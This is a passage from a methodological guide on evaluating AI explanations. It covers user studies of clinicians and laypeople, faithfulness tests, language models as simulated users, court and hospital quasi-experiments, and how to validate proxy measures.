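| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. All four formats significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI, but overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between them. When the AI erred, accuracy dropped significantly more with written explanations than with the prediction alone. The team estimated the difference at 4.8 points using a statistical model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so it could be very small.

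In the table, adding a written explanation gains laypeople 4.8 points when the AI is right and loses them 6.5 when it is wrong. The explanation therefore helps on balance if the AI errs in fewer than about 42% of cases. This threshold is based on treating a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, though few patients would see them that way.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The study's 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which covered 34 skin conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points.

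The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, the smallest of the four. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. Their average gain was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point difference between it and the written explanation wasn't significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better).

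Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. But copying the AI's mistake doesn't lower accuracy when the physician would have got the case wrong anyway. If the physicians alone would have got about 11.5% of these cases right, following the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. Laypeople were right about 70% of the time without the AI, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy much more.

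Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often the physicians followed wrong advice. A researcher would have to count how often the physicians gave the same wrong answer as the AI, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists. This count matters because few of the general practitioners in an experiment described earlier rejected an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. Significantly more of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but here too, a student who ignores the AI and gets the hard cases wrong unaided counts as deferential.

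The order of events may also matter. When physicians saw the AI's advice before giving their own diagnosis, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 points with written explanations, more than with any other format. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. A lab should still copy the order that professionals encounter at work, since a sepsis alert, for example, often arrives before the doctor has formed a view.

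On average, written explanations were the best format for laypeople and the worst for physicians. Neither ranking is statistically reliable, and Xu and colleagues warn that the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Still, a lab has no good reason to assume that a ranking from laypeople will hold for physicians. Preferences can differ too. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study in which people standing in for patients were significantly more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different output.

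Laypeople are the right participants when they are the intended users, as with a phone app that assesses moles. They can also find confusing labels and unreadable charts before the lab takes up doctors' time. It is less clear whether laypeople can stand in for judges. Most judges have no more training in statistics than an educated layperson, so the two groups may read a risk score similarly, but judges have also seen thousands of defendants and know what the law requires.

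### Opinions instead of performance

Ratings take minutes to collect, and they don't require the lab to know which decision was correct. They are also useful because hospital staff are unlikely to read explanations they dislike.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They compared three kinds of explanation:

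- an attribution, which scores how much each reading raised or lowered the risk
- a counterfactual, which shows which readings would have to change for the patient to leave the top 5% of risk
- a rule, which lists conditions that are enough to keep the patient there, such as a high heart rate combined with fast breathing

Attributions had the strongest effects on trust and understanding. The team also asked clinicians to name the five most important readings for each patient before and after each explanation, and attributions changed these lists the most. This measures influence rather than just opinion, but there was no correct list, so the changes could have been better or worse. Attributions also showed 5.6 readings on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other explanations, which may have given them an advantage when clinicians had to name five.

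The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they appeared to be. The clinicians therefore had no wrong prediction to catch, so the survey can't show which explanation would have helped them catch one.

Clinicians can like an explanation and still accept bad advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients, along with a model's predictions of who needed a hospital bed. They preferred SHAP to the two other kinds of explanation because it was simple. They also agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the team had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 36 of every 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

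A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and the hospital may have made mistakes. Every clinician saw explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations caused the overreliance. The wrong predictions also came after the correct ones, when the clinicians might already have learned to trust the model. The clinicians didn't agree on which explanations were good. Two of them reviewed each patient, and no pair's ratings reached even moderate agreement. With only ten clinicians, a different group might have picked a different favourite.

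The fraud analysts in the previous section also felt more confident with explanations but didn't make better decisions. In medical imaging, however, studies reported positive effects on decision-making almost as often as on trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it (73%), and on decision-making in 23 of 34 (68%). These counts don't show how large the gains were or whether the explanations alone produced them. Only six studies measured safety, and two of those found harm.

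Ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether explanations improve diagnostic accuracy, as two studies of melanoma diagnosis illustrate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that dermatologists were significantly more confident and more trusting when explanations came with the AI's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues cite it for finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, reported a gain in accuracy.

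Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers compare them with accuracy. Among Xu's physicians, the correlation between the two was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations, a significant difference. A doctor who feels unsure when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, so written explanations may have helped the physicians in a way that their accuracy didn't show. For laypeople, however, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

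### Checking the explanation against the model

A lab can test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, without recruiting participants. This helps explain why many more of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claimed to have tested faithfulness than claimed to have run a user study.

The simplest measure is agreement, or how often an explanation gives the same answer as the model. The Pavia researchers used AraucanaXAI, which summarises the model's behaviour on cases similar to one patient's as a short set of if-then rules. The rules matched the model's answer for 48 of 50 patients, and SHAP matched it for all 50.

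SHAP's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its values add up to the model's output by design. Suppose a sepsis model gives the average patient a 10% risk and a particular patient a 30% risk. Two explanations divide the 20-percentage-point difference as follows.

| | Explanation A (points) | Explanation B (points) | Fall in risk when the lab resets the reading (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
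| Rising heart rate | +12 | +3 | 12 |
| Low blood pressure | +5 | +5 | 4 |
| Recent surgery | +3 | +12 | 3 |
| Total added to the average | +20 | +20 | |

Both explanations reach 30%, so both agree perfectly with the model, but they would direct the doctor to different parts of the record. To choose between them, the lab can reset one reading at a time to a typical value and run the model again. The last column gives invented results for this test. Explanation A differs from the real change by 0, 1 and 0 points, an average error of 0.3. Explanation B is off by 9, 1 and 9, an average of 6.3, so it is much less faithful.

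Because readings interact, the separate falls in this test needn't add up to 20, even for a good explanation. Resetting one reading can also create a record of a patient who couldn't exist, and the model may behave oddly on it.

A more basic problem is that faithfulness measures how well an explanation reflects the model, not whether the model is right about the patient. If the model overrates the danger of recent surgery, a faithful explanation will list surgery as a reason. An experienced doctor may spot the mistake, while a junior one may find it convincing. A faithful explanation can also be far too long to read during a ward round.

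Faithfulness tests are a sensible way to screen explanations before a study with people, because studying explanations that misdescribe the model wastes doctors' time. They are also the natural way to check explanations after a hospital updates its model. For an engineer looking for faults in the model, faithfulness may be most of what matters.

### Simulated users

A lab can also replace the participants with software. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed algorithmic agents, machine learning models trained to do a user's task using an explanation. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* similarly uses "proxy humans", which are trained on examples that pair the information a person would see with the correct answer to the task.

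If the agent does better with an explanation, the explanation must contain something useful. But a trained agent processes every number it receives, without fatigue or boredom, so its improvement doesn't show that a doctor would notice the useful information. Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task failed because of this difference between information being present and people noticing it.

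Language models have since taken over much of this role, because experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale. *ConSim* (2025) describes the procedure in three phases. The language model is first given a description of the task and a general explanation of the AI under study. It is then given examples with that AI's outputs. Finally, it predicts the AI's outputs on new examples.

The usual score is the accuracy of these predictions with explanations minus their accuracy without them. If a language model predicts 62 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 74 with them, the explanations score 12 points.

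*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. For example, a language model could use background knowledge to guess that an AI will classify a glowing film review as "positive", without reading the explanation. If it gets 95% of cases right this way, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 percentage points. An explanation can also reveal the answer directly. A note that a mole "is suspicious because of its irregular border" tells anyone the AI's output, even if they don't understand how the AI works.

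To test for the first problem, the lab can add a placebo arm in which the language model gets explanations from other cases. If its score stays the same, it wasn't using the explanations. To test for the second, the lab can remove phrases that state the output and measure how much of the gain remains.

Neither check shows that people would respond in the same way, so the lab needs human participants to test that. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes prediction experiments with both human users and language models, which let researchers compare the two directly.

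Simulated participants did poorly in one large comparison with real people, though the study tested medical chatbots, not explanations. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose what to do. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

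| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Bean and colleagues found that people with a chatbot did no better than people who chose their own source of information. The models contained the medical knowledge, but most of it was lost in the exchange with the user. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure.

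All three models are now old, and a newer one might imitate a confused patient better. The study also didn't directly test simulated doctors reading a list of reasons, which involves no conversation. But its participants needed no special training, so in that respect they were easier to imitate than doctors. A lab that wants to replace sepsis specialists with a language model should have evidence that the substitution works for those specialists.

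Simulated users are most useful early on. A lab with twenty versions of an explanation can use simulated users to discard the versions that carry no information and to find ambiguous instructions before any participant sees them. It can then test the two or three best versions on doctors. The lab shouldn't report the simulated rankings as evidence about what professionals would do until it has compared some of those rankings with results from real professionals.

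## Learning from changes an institution is already making

Hospitals and courts often change their software and rules in ways that affect live decisions. Studying these changes can show what professionals do when a real patient or defendant depends on them, which experiments with past cases or online workers can't. If a hospital starts showing the reasons for its sepsis alerts in some wards before others, a lab can use the wards' records to compare them without launching a trial. Researchers call this a quasi-experiment because the institution doesn't choose at random who gets the change.

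| What the institution does | What the lab compares | What has to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds explanations to some wards first | The change in early wards with the change in later wards | Without explanations, both groups would have changed by the same amount | Compare their trends before the roll-out |
| Shows explanations only above a certain risk score | Cases just above and just below the cut-off | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and staff don't push scores across it | Look for scores bunched on one side, or patients who differ in age or diagnosis |
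| Updates every screen on one date | Cases just before and just after | Nothing else affected decisions around that date | Look for a change among staff who never saw the new screen |
| Assigns cases by rota to professionals, only some of whom see explanations | Decisions by the two groups | The rota ignores what the case is like, and the groups would otherwise decide alike | Compare their cases, and their decisions before explanations arrived |

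Suppose correct decisions rise from 70% to 75% in wards that get explanations in March, and from 71% to 73% in wards that don't get them until September. The rise in the later wards suggests that accuracy would have risen by 2 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the explanations is 5 − 2 = 3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if some wards make better decisions than others to begin with. It fails if the hospital started with the wards whose staff were keenest and those wards were already improving faster. It also becomes harder to use after September, when every ward has explanations.

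Such a comparison needs more cases than a trial. Extending the earlier sample-size formula to four groups gives about 7,000 cases in each, or 28,000 in total, compared with 7,100 for a trial that randomises cases. The 28,000 would rise after allowing for similarities between cases on the same ward. But each case costs much less because the hospital already has the records.

A rota can also help with the selective labels problem. Suppose two bail judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 110 offend, and the lenient one releases 900, of whom 230 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 300 people include 120 who offend and 180 who don't. The strict judge therefore wrongly detains at least 180 people. This calculation doesn't work if the judges disagree about who is risky, so the lab should check that the lenient judge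 releases more people in every type of case.

### What a cut-off showed in Virginia

The court studies below concern risk scores and the recommendations attached to them. None tests an explanation, but their methods would work for testing one.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores to sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders whose risk scores were just above or just below a cut-off. Those just below it, who were recommended for alternatives to jail or prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

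Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the policy began. This time they found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

The two results are compatible. The comparison at the cut-off measures how judges responded to one recommendation instead of another, while the second comparison measures the effect of the whole policy. Judges gave low scorers shorter sentences and high scorers longer ones, so the changes cancelled out. We can also learn little from a cut-off about cases far from it. If a hospital showed reasons only for patients with a predicted sepsis risk above 20%, the reasons might sway doctors' decisions about patients near 20%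 but change nothing for patients who obviously needed treatment.

Virginia's judges often departed from the recommendations. Of the people recommended for diversion, they kept fewer than half out of jail or prison. They were particularly lenient with young defendants, who received higher risk scores because of their age but whom courts traditionally consider less to blame. The policy raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

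An explanation might matter here, because a judge who sees that youth accounts for much of a high score can discount it, but the Virginia data can't be used to test this.

### A recommendation added to an unchanged score

Kentucky comes closer to a test of explanations, because its scoring formula stayed the same while the information given to judges changed. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the formula in use from March 2011 classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

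Megan Stevenson studied the whole policy in 2018, using an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Her study measured the combined effect of several changes the policy made at once.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk label. Both change between 13 and 14 points, where the label goes from moderate to high. Albright therefore compared defendants with those two scores and subtracted the gap that already existed before June 2011. In an invented example, judges originally spared 35% of defendants with 13 points from money bail and 30% of those with 14. If the figures are 47% and 30% after the policy,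 the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 17, and the recommendation accounts for the extra 12.

With this method, Albright found that decisions without money bail became about 40% more common near the cut-off. Part of that increase could have come from the policy's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To estimate how often judges already used risk levels, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. She compared the gap there before and after the policy, which suggested that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimated the recommendation's own effect at 30% to 40%.

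As another check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Judges could easily see without a score that these defendants were low risk, yet decisions not to require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if someone they released later offended. Explanations could have the same effect. A judge with a printed list of reasons might feel safer releasing people without getting better at choosing whom to release.

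An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. A study of an explanation roll-out should therefore report results for each court or ward as well as the average.

### When the decisions changed before anyone saw the score

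Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched from an older risk tool to the PSA in June 2014. Around the same time, it trained court staff in pretrial practice, and its leadership changed soon afterwards. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) studied these changes for the research organisation MDRC. They used trends from January 2012 to May 2014 to predict what would have happened without the changes.

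Six months after the switch, the court was setting money bail in 40.4% of cases, compared with a predicted 51.1%. There was no evidence that missed court dates or new charges had increased. Anyone comparing the county before and after the switch could easily have credited the PSA for these results.

But defendants in Mecklenburg first see a magistrate, before staff have prepared the PSA. Only those still in jail then see a judge, who receives it. The table shows how often defendants could go home on a written promise or a bond that required no payment up front.

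| Decision | Had the PSA? | Predicted | Observed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final release decision, all cases | Judges only | 36.9% | 46.6% | +9.7 |
| Magistrate's decision | No | 18.0% | 29.8% | +11.8 |
| Judge's first decision, domestic violence cases | Yes | 35.6% | 39.3% | +3.7 |

The magistrates, who never saw the score, changed their decisions the most. Their increase is larger than the overall increase, presumably because judges would have released some of the same people a day later. Training or a change in the county's culture is a more likely cause than the PSA.

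Redcross and colleagues couldn't just look at judges' decisions in all cases, because the magistrates had changed which cases reached the judges. Suppose judges used to see 80 of every 100 people arrested and released 40 of those 80, or 50%. If magistrates start releasing 12 of those 40 themselves, judges see 68 people and release 28, or 41%. The judges appear stricter even though no judge has changed a decision.

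Domestic violence cases avoid this problem because only a judge can set release conditions in the first 48 hours. Decisions there stayed close to the existing trend, which suggests that the PSA had little effect on judges. However, these cases are unusual, and the judges had already been getting scores from the older tool, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a court that had never used such a tool.

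A hospital that adds explanations to its sepsis alert may also retrain its doctors and revise its guidelines. To isolate the effect of the explanations, a lab should look for doctors who got the other changes but not the explanations, perhaps on a ward that kept the old screen for a few months. If their decisions improve as much as those of doctors who saw the explanations, the explanations probably aren't responsible for the improvement.

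### A dated change and a record of who looked

The clearest evidence from an existing change would come from an institution that started showing explanations on a known date and kept everything else the same, including the model and the alert threshold. Of the court studies above, Albright's comes closest, but it examines recommendations about what a judge should do rather than explanations of why a model produced its output.

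The lab should check that the model stayed the same. It can run a sample of old records through the versions used before and after the date. The two versions should give identical scores, and the number of alerts per day shouldn't jump.

The lab also needs the interface logs, the software's automatic record of what it displayed and what users clicked. For each case, the logs should include the prediction, whether an explanation was available, who opened it and when, and the time of the decision. If a doctor ordered antibiotics before opening the explanation, the explanation can't have influenced that order.

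Logs can show that explanations don't fully account for an improvement. Suppose accuracy rises by 3 percentage points after the update, but doctors opened the explanations in only 2% of cases. Even if every opening turned a wrong decision into a right one, the explanations would account for only 2 of the 3 points. The rest must have another cause, unless doctors applied what they had learned from the explanations to other cases.

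If doctors opened the explanations in 25% of cases and overall accuracy rose by 1 percentage point, the average gain in the opened cases would be 4 points, assuming the explanations made no difference in the other cases. This calculation avoids comparing opened cases with unopened ones, which are probably easier. Explanations that appear automatically are harder to study because the log records that they were on the screen but not whether anyone read them.

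Outside events can spoil a before-and-after comparison even when the date of the change is clear. Dane County began showing the PSA in every case in January 2020, which gave researchers a chance to compare decisions before and after that date. MDRC's *Pretrial Justice Collaborative Descriptive & Racial Disparity Analysis* (2023) shows why this would be difficult. COVID-19 shut the county down that March. At 150 to 300 assessed cases a month, January and February would provide only about 300 to 600 cases. The typical case had been taking about seven months, so most of these would still have been open when the shutdown began, and the pandemic could also have affected those defendants' later behavior.

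### Hospitals that already randomise

Some hospitals randomise small changes to their own routines, much as technology companies test two versions of a web page. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, describe such a programme at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. It tests whether work such as alerting doctors and calling recently discharged patients does any good. In a single year, the system had shown doctors millions of alerts and made about 19,000 of these calls.

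To test the wording or layout of an alert, a hospital can write two versions and have its record system show one or the other, for instance depending on whether the patient's number is odd or even. Doctors see the alert in their normal work, and the system already records how they respond and what they order, so nobody has to recruit participants or enter data by hand.

Healthcare Innovation's *NYU Langone Health Uses Randomization to Study Quality Improvement* (2020) reported that the NYU Langone team was working with 16 departments and had completed 15 trials. The team's later review, *Using Rapid Randomized Trials to Improve Health Care Systems*, draws on more than 20 projects. It argues that because each test is cheap and quick, a hospital doesn't have to get a change right the first time. Healthcare IT News' *NYU Langone Health implements randomized quality tests* reports that the work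 costs less than $350,000 a year, which pays for a small staff that includes a data analyst and a statistician.

Some of the lessons were about what to stop doing. After the programme tested the calls to discharged patients, NYU Langone Health announced that staff might need new scripts or might call only high-risk patients, which suggests that calling everyone had achieved little. NYU Langone Health's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* page also lists a change to a vaccination alert that made it appear much less often but apparently lowered the vaccination rate slightly. A hospital has to decide whether fewer interruptions justify such a drop.

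The length of a test depends on how common the alert is. At Vanderbilt, the average type of alert appeared about 30 times a day, and staff accepted 12.3% of all alerts. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 2,500 alerts per arm, or nearly six months for an alert of average frequency. An alert that appears ten times as often would need less than three weeks. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat the alerts as independent.

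### Adding an explanation arm

An outside lab could ask a hospital with such a programme to add an arm to a test it has already planned. If the hospital is about to compare two wordings of a sepsis alert, the lab could supply a third version that has the first wording plus the model's three strongest reasons. The model and the trigger would be the same in every arm, so comparing the first and third versions would measure the effect of adding the explanation. The hospital could still compare its two wordings, though the test would take longer because the alerts would be split three ways.

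The lab could start with an alert that follows a simple rule, as many do. One example is a reminder that appears when a patient with diabetes hasn't had an eye examination for a year. In one arm, the reminder could show only that the examination is due, and in the other it could also show the diagnosis and the date of the last examination. The result might not apply to explanations of an opaque model, but the lab would learn whether the hospital's software can run the comparison and whether its logs are good enough for a study.

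The lab may prefer to randomise doctors or clinics rather than individual patients, to limit contamination. NYU's project list includes two cluster-randomised tests of decision-support tools, one for heart failure and one for blood in the urine.

The main outcome should again be how often doctors decide correctly, rather than how often they accept the alert. Experts could judge the decisions in a random sample of cases. Testing many versions, like testing many outcomes, makes a chance finding more likely, so the best-performing version needs to be tested again on new cases. The lab's arm may need an ethics review even if the hospital's own test doesn't.

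### Reanalysing a finished trial

A lab can also work with data that others have released, as several teams have done with the public Dane County dataset, which covers the 1,891 first-year cases. A lab can use these data to practise its analysis and to plan its own trial with realistic figures, but no reanalysis can supply the missing arm in which the commissioner sees the scores alone.

One reanalysis could offer a hint about explanations. Two defendants can have the same score for different reasons, such as a pending charge in one case and older convictions in the other. If the released data list these factors separately, a lab could measure the printout's effect for each set of reasons among defendants with the same score. A much larger effect for pending charges would suggest that the commissioner was using the facts as well as the score. It wouldn't prove this, because defendants with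 pending charges may differ in other ways that affect how the commissioner uses the score.

The sample is also small for this purpose. The printout's 5.6-point effect on agreement had a standard error of 2 points. If the lab splits the cases into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has a standard error of about 4 points. The lab could then reliably detect only a difference of at least about 11 points, which is roughly how large the difference would be if the whole effect came from one group.

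Released data also make it easy to find patterns that are only noise. In the figures from Imai and colleagues, 92% of non-white women received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 79% when he didn't. That gap is statistically significant on its own, but it is the largest among four groups defined by race and sex, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the four would show a gap this unlikely by luck. A lab should therefore write down its question before opening the file. And because every team would be using the same 1,891 cases, two teams that reach the same result haven't confirmed it independently.

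## Choosing a substitute and stating what it supports

A lab that can't run a deployment study should start by writing the sentence it hopes to publish. If that sentence is "doctors make better decisions with this explanation", a survey of doctors' opinions can't support it, however many reply. The lab then has to run a stronger study or weaken its claim. Which studies it can run depends mostly on the people and data it can reach.

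### What the lab can reach

A lab with no institutional partner should first ask who will use the explanation. If members of the public will use it, online participants are the real users and their decisions are direct evidence. If doctors or judges will use it, the lab can check the explanation against the model, try it on simulated users and ask laypeople to predict the model's output, but none of these methods supports a claim about professional decisions. Professionals can join an online experiment without their employer's involvement, so the lab should try to recruit some before it settles for laypeople.

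If a lab has access to professionals, its choice of substitute depends on how many will take part. Ten doctors can explain how they make a decision and find faults in an interface, but a comparison of their accuracy would be mostly noise. A study in which about 60 doctors each decide ten past cases that the model gets wrong can detect a large change in overreliance. Detecting a small gain in overall accuracy takes thousands of decisions.

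A lab with access to records or software should ask whether the institution already randomises its alerts, because adding an explanation arm gives the strongest evidence for the least work. If it doesn't, the lab can look for a staggered roll-out or a change with a known date. If the institution has never shown explanations, the lab can still use the records as a source of realistic cases for an offline experiment.

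| Substitute | Question it answers | What is replaced | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness test | Does the explanation match the model's behaviour? | Users, task and outcome | It describes this model accurately on these cases |
| Simulated users | Does the explanation contain usable information? | Users | Software can use it to do the task better |
| Forward simulation | Can people predict the model's output? | The decision, and often the professionals | It helped these people predict this model |
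| Professionals' ratings | Do professionals like it? | The decision and its outcome | These professionals preferred it |
| Laypeople deciding | Does it change laypeople's decisions? | Professionals and consequences | It changed laypeople's decisions on these cases |
| Professionals deciding past cases | Does it change professionals' decisions when nothing is at stake? | Live cases and consequences | It changed these professionals' decisions on past cases |
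| A change the institution is making | Did live decisions change when explanations arrived? | Random assignment | It probably changed live decisions, if the groups would otherwise have changed alike |
| An arm added to a hospital's own test | Does it change live decisions? | Often the patient's outcome | It changed live decisions in this hospital |

The last row is a small deployment study, so a lab that can get it hardly needs a substitute.

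### What would validate a proxy

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A drug trial may take years to show whether patients have fewer strokes, so researchers often measure blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is then called a surrogate endpoint, and strokes are the target outcome. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, say that validating a surrogate means establishing that a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the target outcome. Blood pressure meets this standard for drugs. Across 123 trials with 613,815 participants, larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes and deaths. Manyara and colleagues add that a procedure on the kidney's nerves would need its own evidence, even though it also lowers blood pressure.

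Explanation methods take the place of the drugs. Researchers must measure how several methods affect both the proxy and real decisions, and the effect on the proxy must predict the effect on decisions. Suppose a lab measures how much four methods improve laypeople's ability to predict a sepsis model's output, and two hospitals run deployment studies of the same four methods. The figures are invented gains, in percentage points, over the same task without an explanation.

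| Method | Gain in predicting the model | Gain in correct decisions, hospital A | Gain in correct decisions, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of three readings | +4 | +1 | +2 |
| Similar patients | +8 | +2 | +1 |
| If-then rule | +12 | +3 | 0 |
| Written paragraph | +16 | +4 | −2 |

In hospital A, each four-point gain on the proxy corresponds to a one-point improvement in decisions. The lab could use the proxy to choose a method there and guess that a fifth method with a proxy gain of 10 would improve decisions by about 2.5 points. In hospital B, the proxy ranks the methods in the reverse order of their effect on decisions, so a lab that trusted it would pick the only method that does harm.

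A proxy that is valid in one hospital can be misleading in another. Hospital B's doctors, for example, might be busier. The written paragraph makes the model's answer easy to predict because it gives reasons for that answer, and a doctor with no time to check those reasons accepts the answer. If the paragraph raises accuracy by 2 points where the model is right and lowers it by 18 where the model is wrong, and the model is wrong in a fifth of cases, accuracy falls by 2 points overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 18 = −2).

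With only four methods, a proxy unrelated to decisions would also match the whole ranking by chance one time in 24, or one time in six with three methods.

### Why a correlation across users is not enough

Researchers often defend a proxy by showing that people who score well on it also decide well. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a medical case in which this kind of evidence was misleading. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and a drug made those heartbeats rarer, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death.

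The same thing can happen with explanations. Suppose doctors rate one of two explanations and then decide cases with it.

| | Correct, doctors who rated it low | Correct, doctors who rated it high | Doctors who rated it high | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of readings | 74% | 82% | 30% | 76.4% |
| Written paragraph | 68% | 76% | 70% | 73.6% |

With either explanation, doctors who rated it high were 8 points more accurate. Yet the paragraph received far more high ratings than the other explanation and led to worse decisions. Experienced doctors might both rate explanations higher and make better decisions, in which case getting other doctors to give high ratings would not in itself improve their decisions.

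*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a correlation of this kind. People who thought the explanations had more explanatory power made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). This doesn't establish that an explanation designed to earn higher ratings would reduce errors. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks such individual-level associations above mere plausibility but below evidence that effects on the surrogate track effects on the target. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* notes that one trial can supply the individual-level correlation, but showing that the effects track each other requires several.

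### How far anyone has got

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) called for proxy tasks with a verified connection to real tasks. Since then, researchers have mostly compared proxy tasks with each other rather than with real ones.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had 200 lay participants predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph. The highlighting was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and participants' average accuracy was 69%, 62%, 54% and 52% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Large losses of faithfulness lowered accuracy, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, so a lab can't assume that every improvement on a faithfulness test helps people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated metrics for counterfactual explanations align only weakly with people's ratings,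 and that combining the metrics doesn't reliably help.

Simulated users have a better record when the difference is large. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had trained software and 20 online workers per arm predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased.

| Explanation | Software correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
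| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM (a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

People and the software both did best with LIME by a wide margin. The other explanations ranked in exactly the opposite order for people as for the software, though the differences among people weren't significant. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between simulated users may not carry over to people.

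In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested simulated users on the fraud analysts' task. Explanations brought no significant gain for the simulated users or the analysts, which the researchers count as agreement. But the score alone ranked third of four with the simulated users and first with the analysts. Because the error margins overlap, both results are inconclusive, and their similarity is weak support for using simulated users as a proxy.

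*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gives a condition under which a language model will rank two explanations as people do. The model's errors about the two must differ by less than the true gap between them. Suppose explanations X and Y actually add 3 points and 1 point. If the model overstates X by 4 and Y by 5, its estimates are 7 and 6, and X still ranks first. If it overstates Y by 8 instead, its estimates are 7 and 9, and Y ranks first. Real explanations often differ by only a point or two, so small differences in error are enough to reverse their order.

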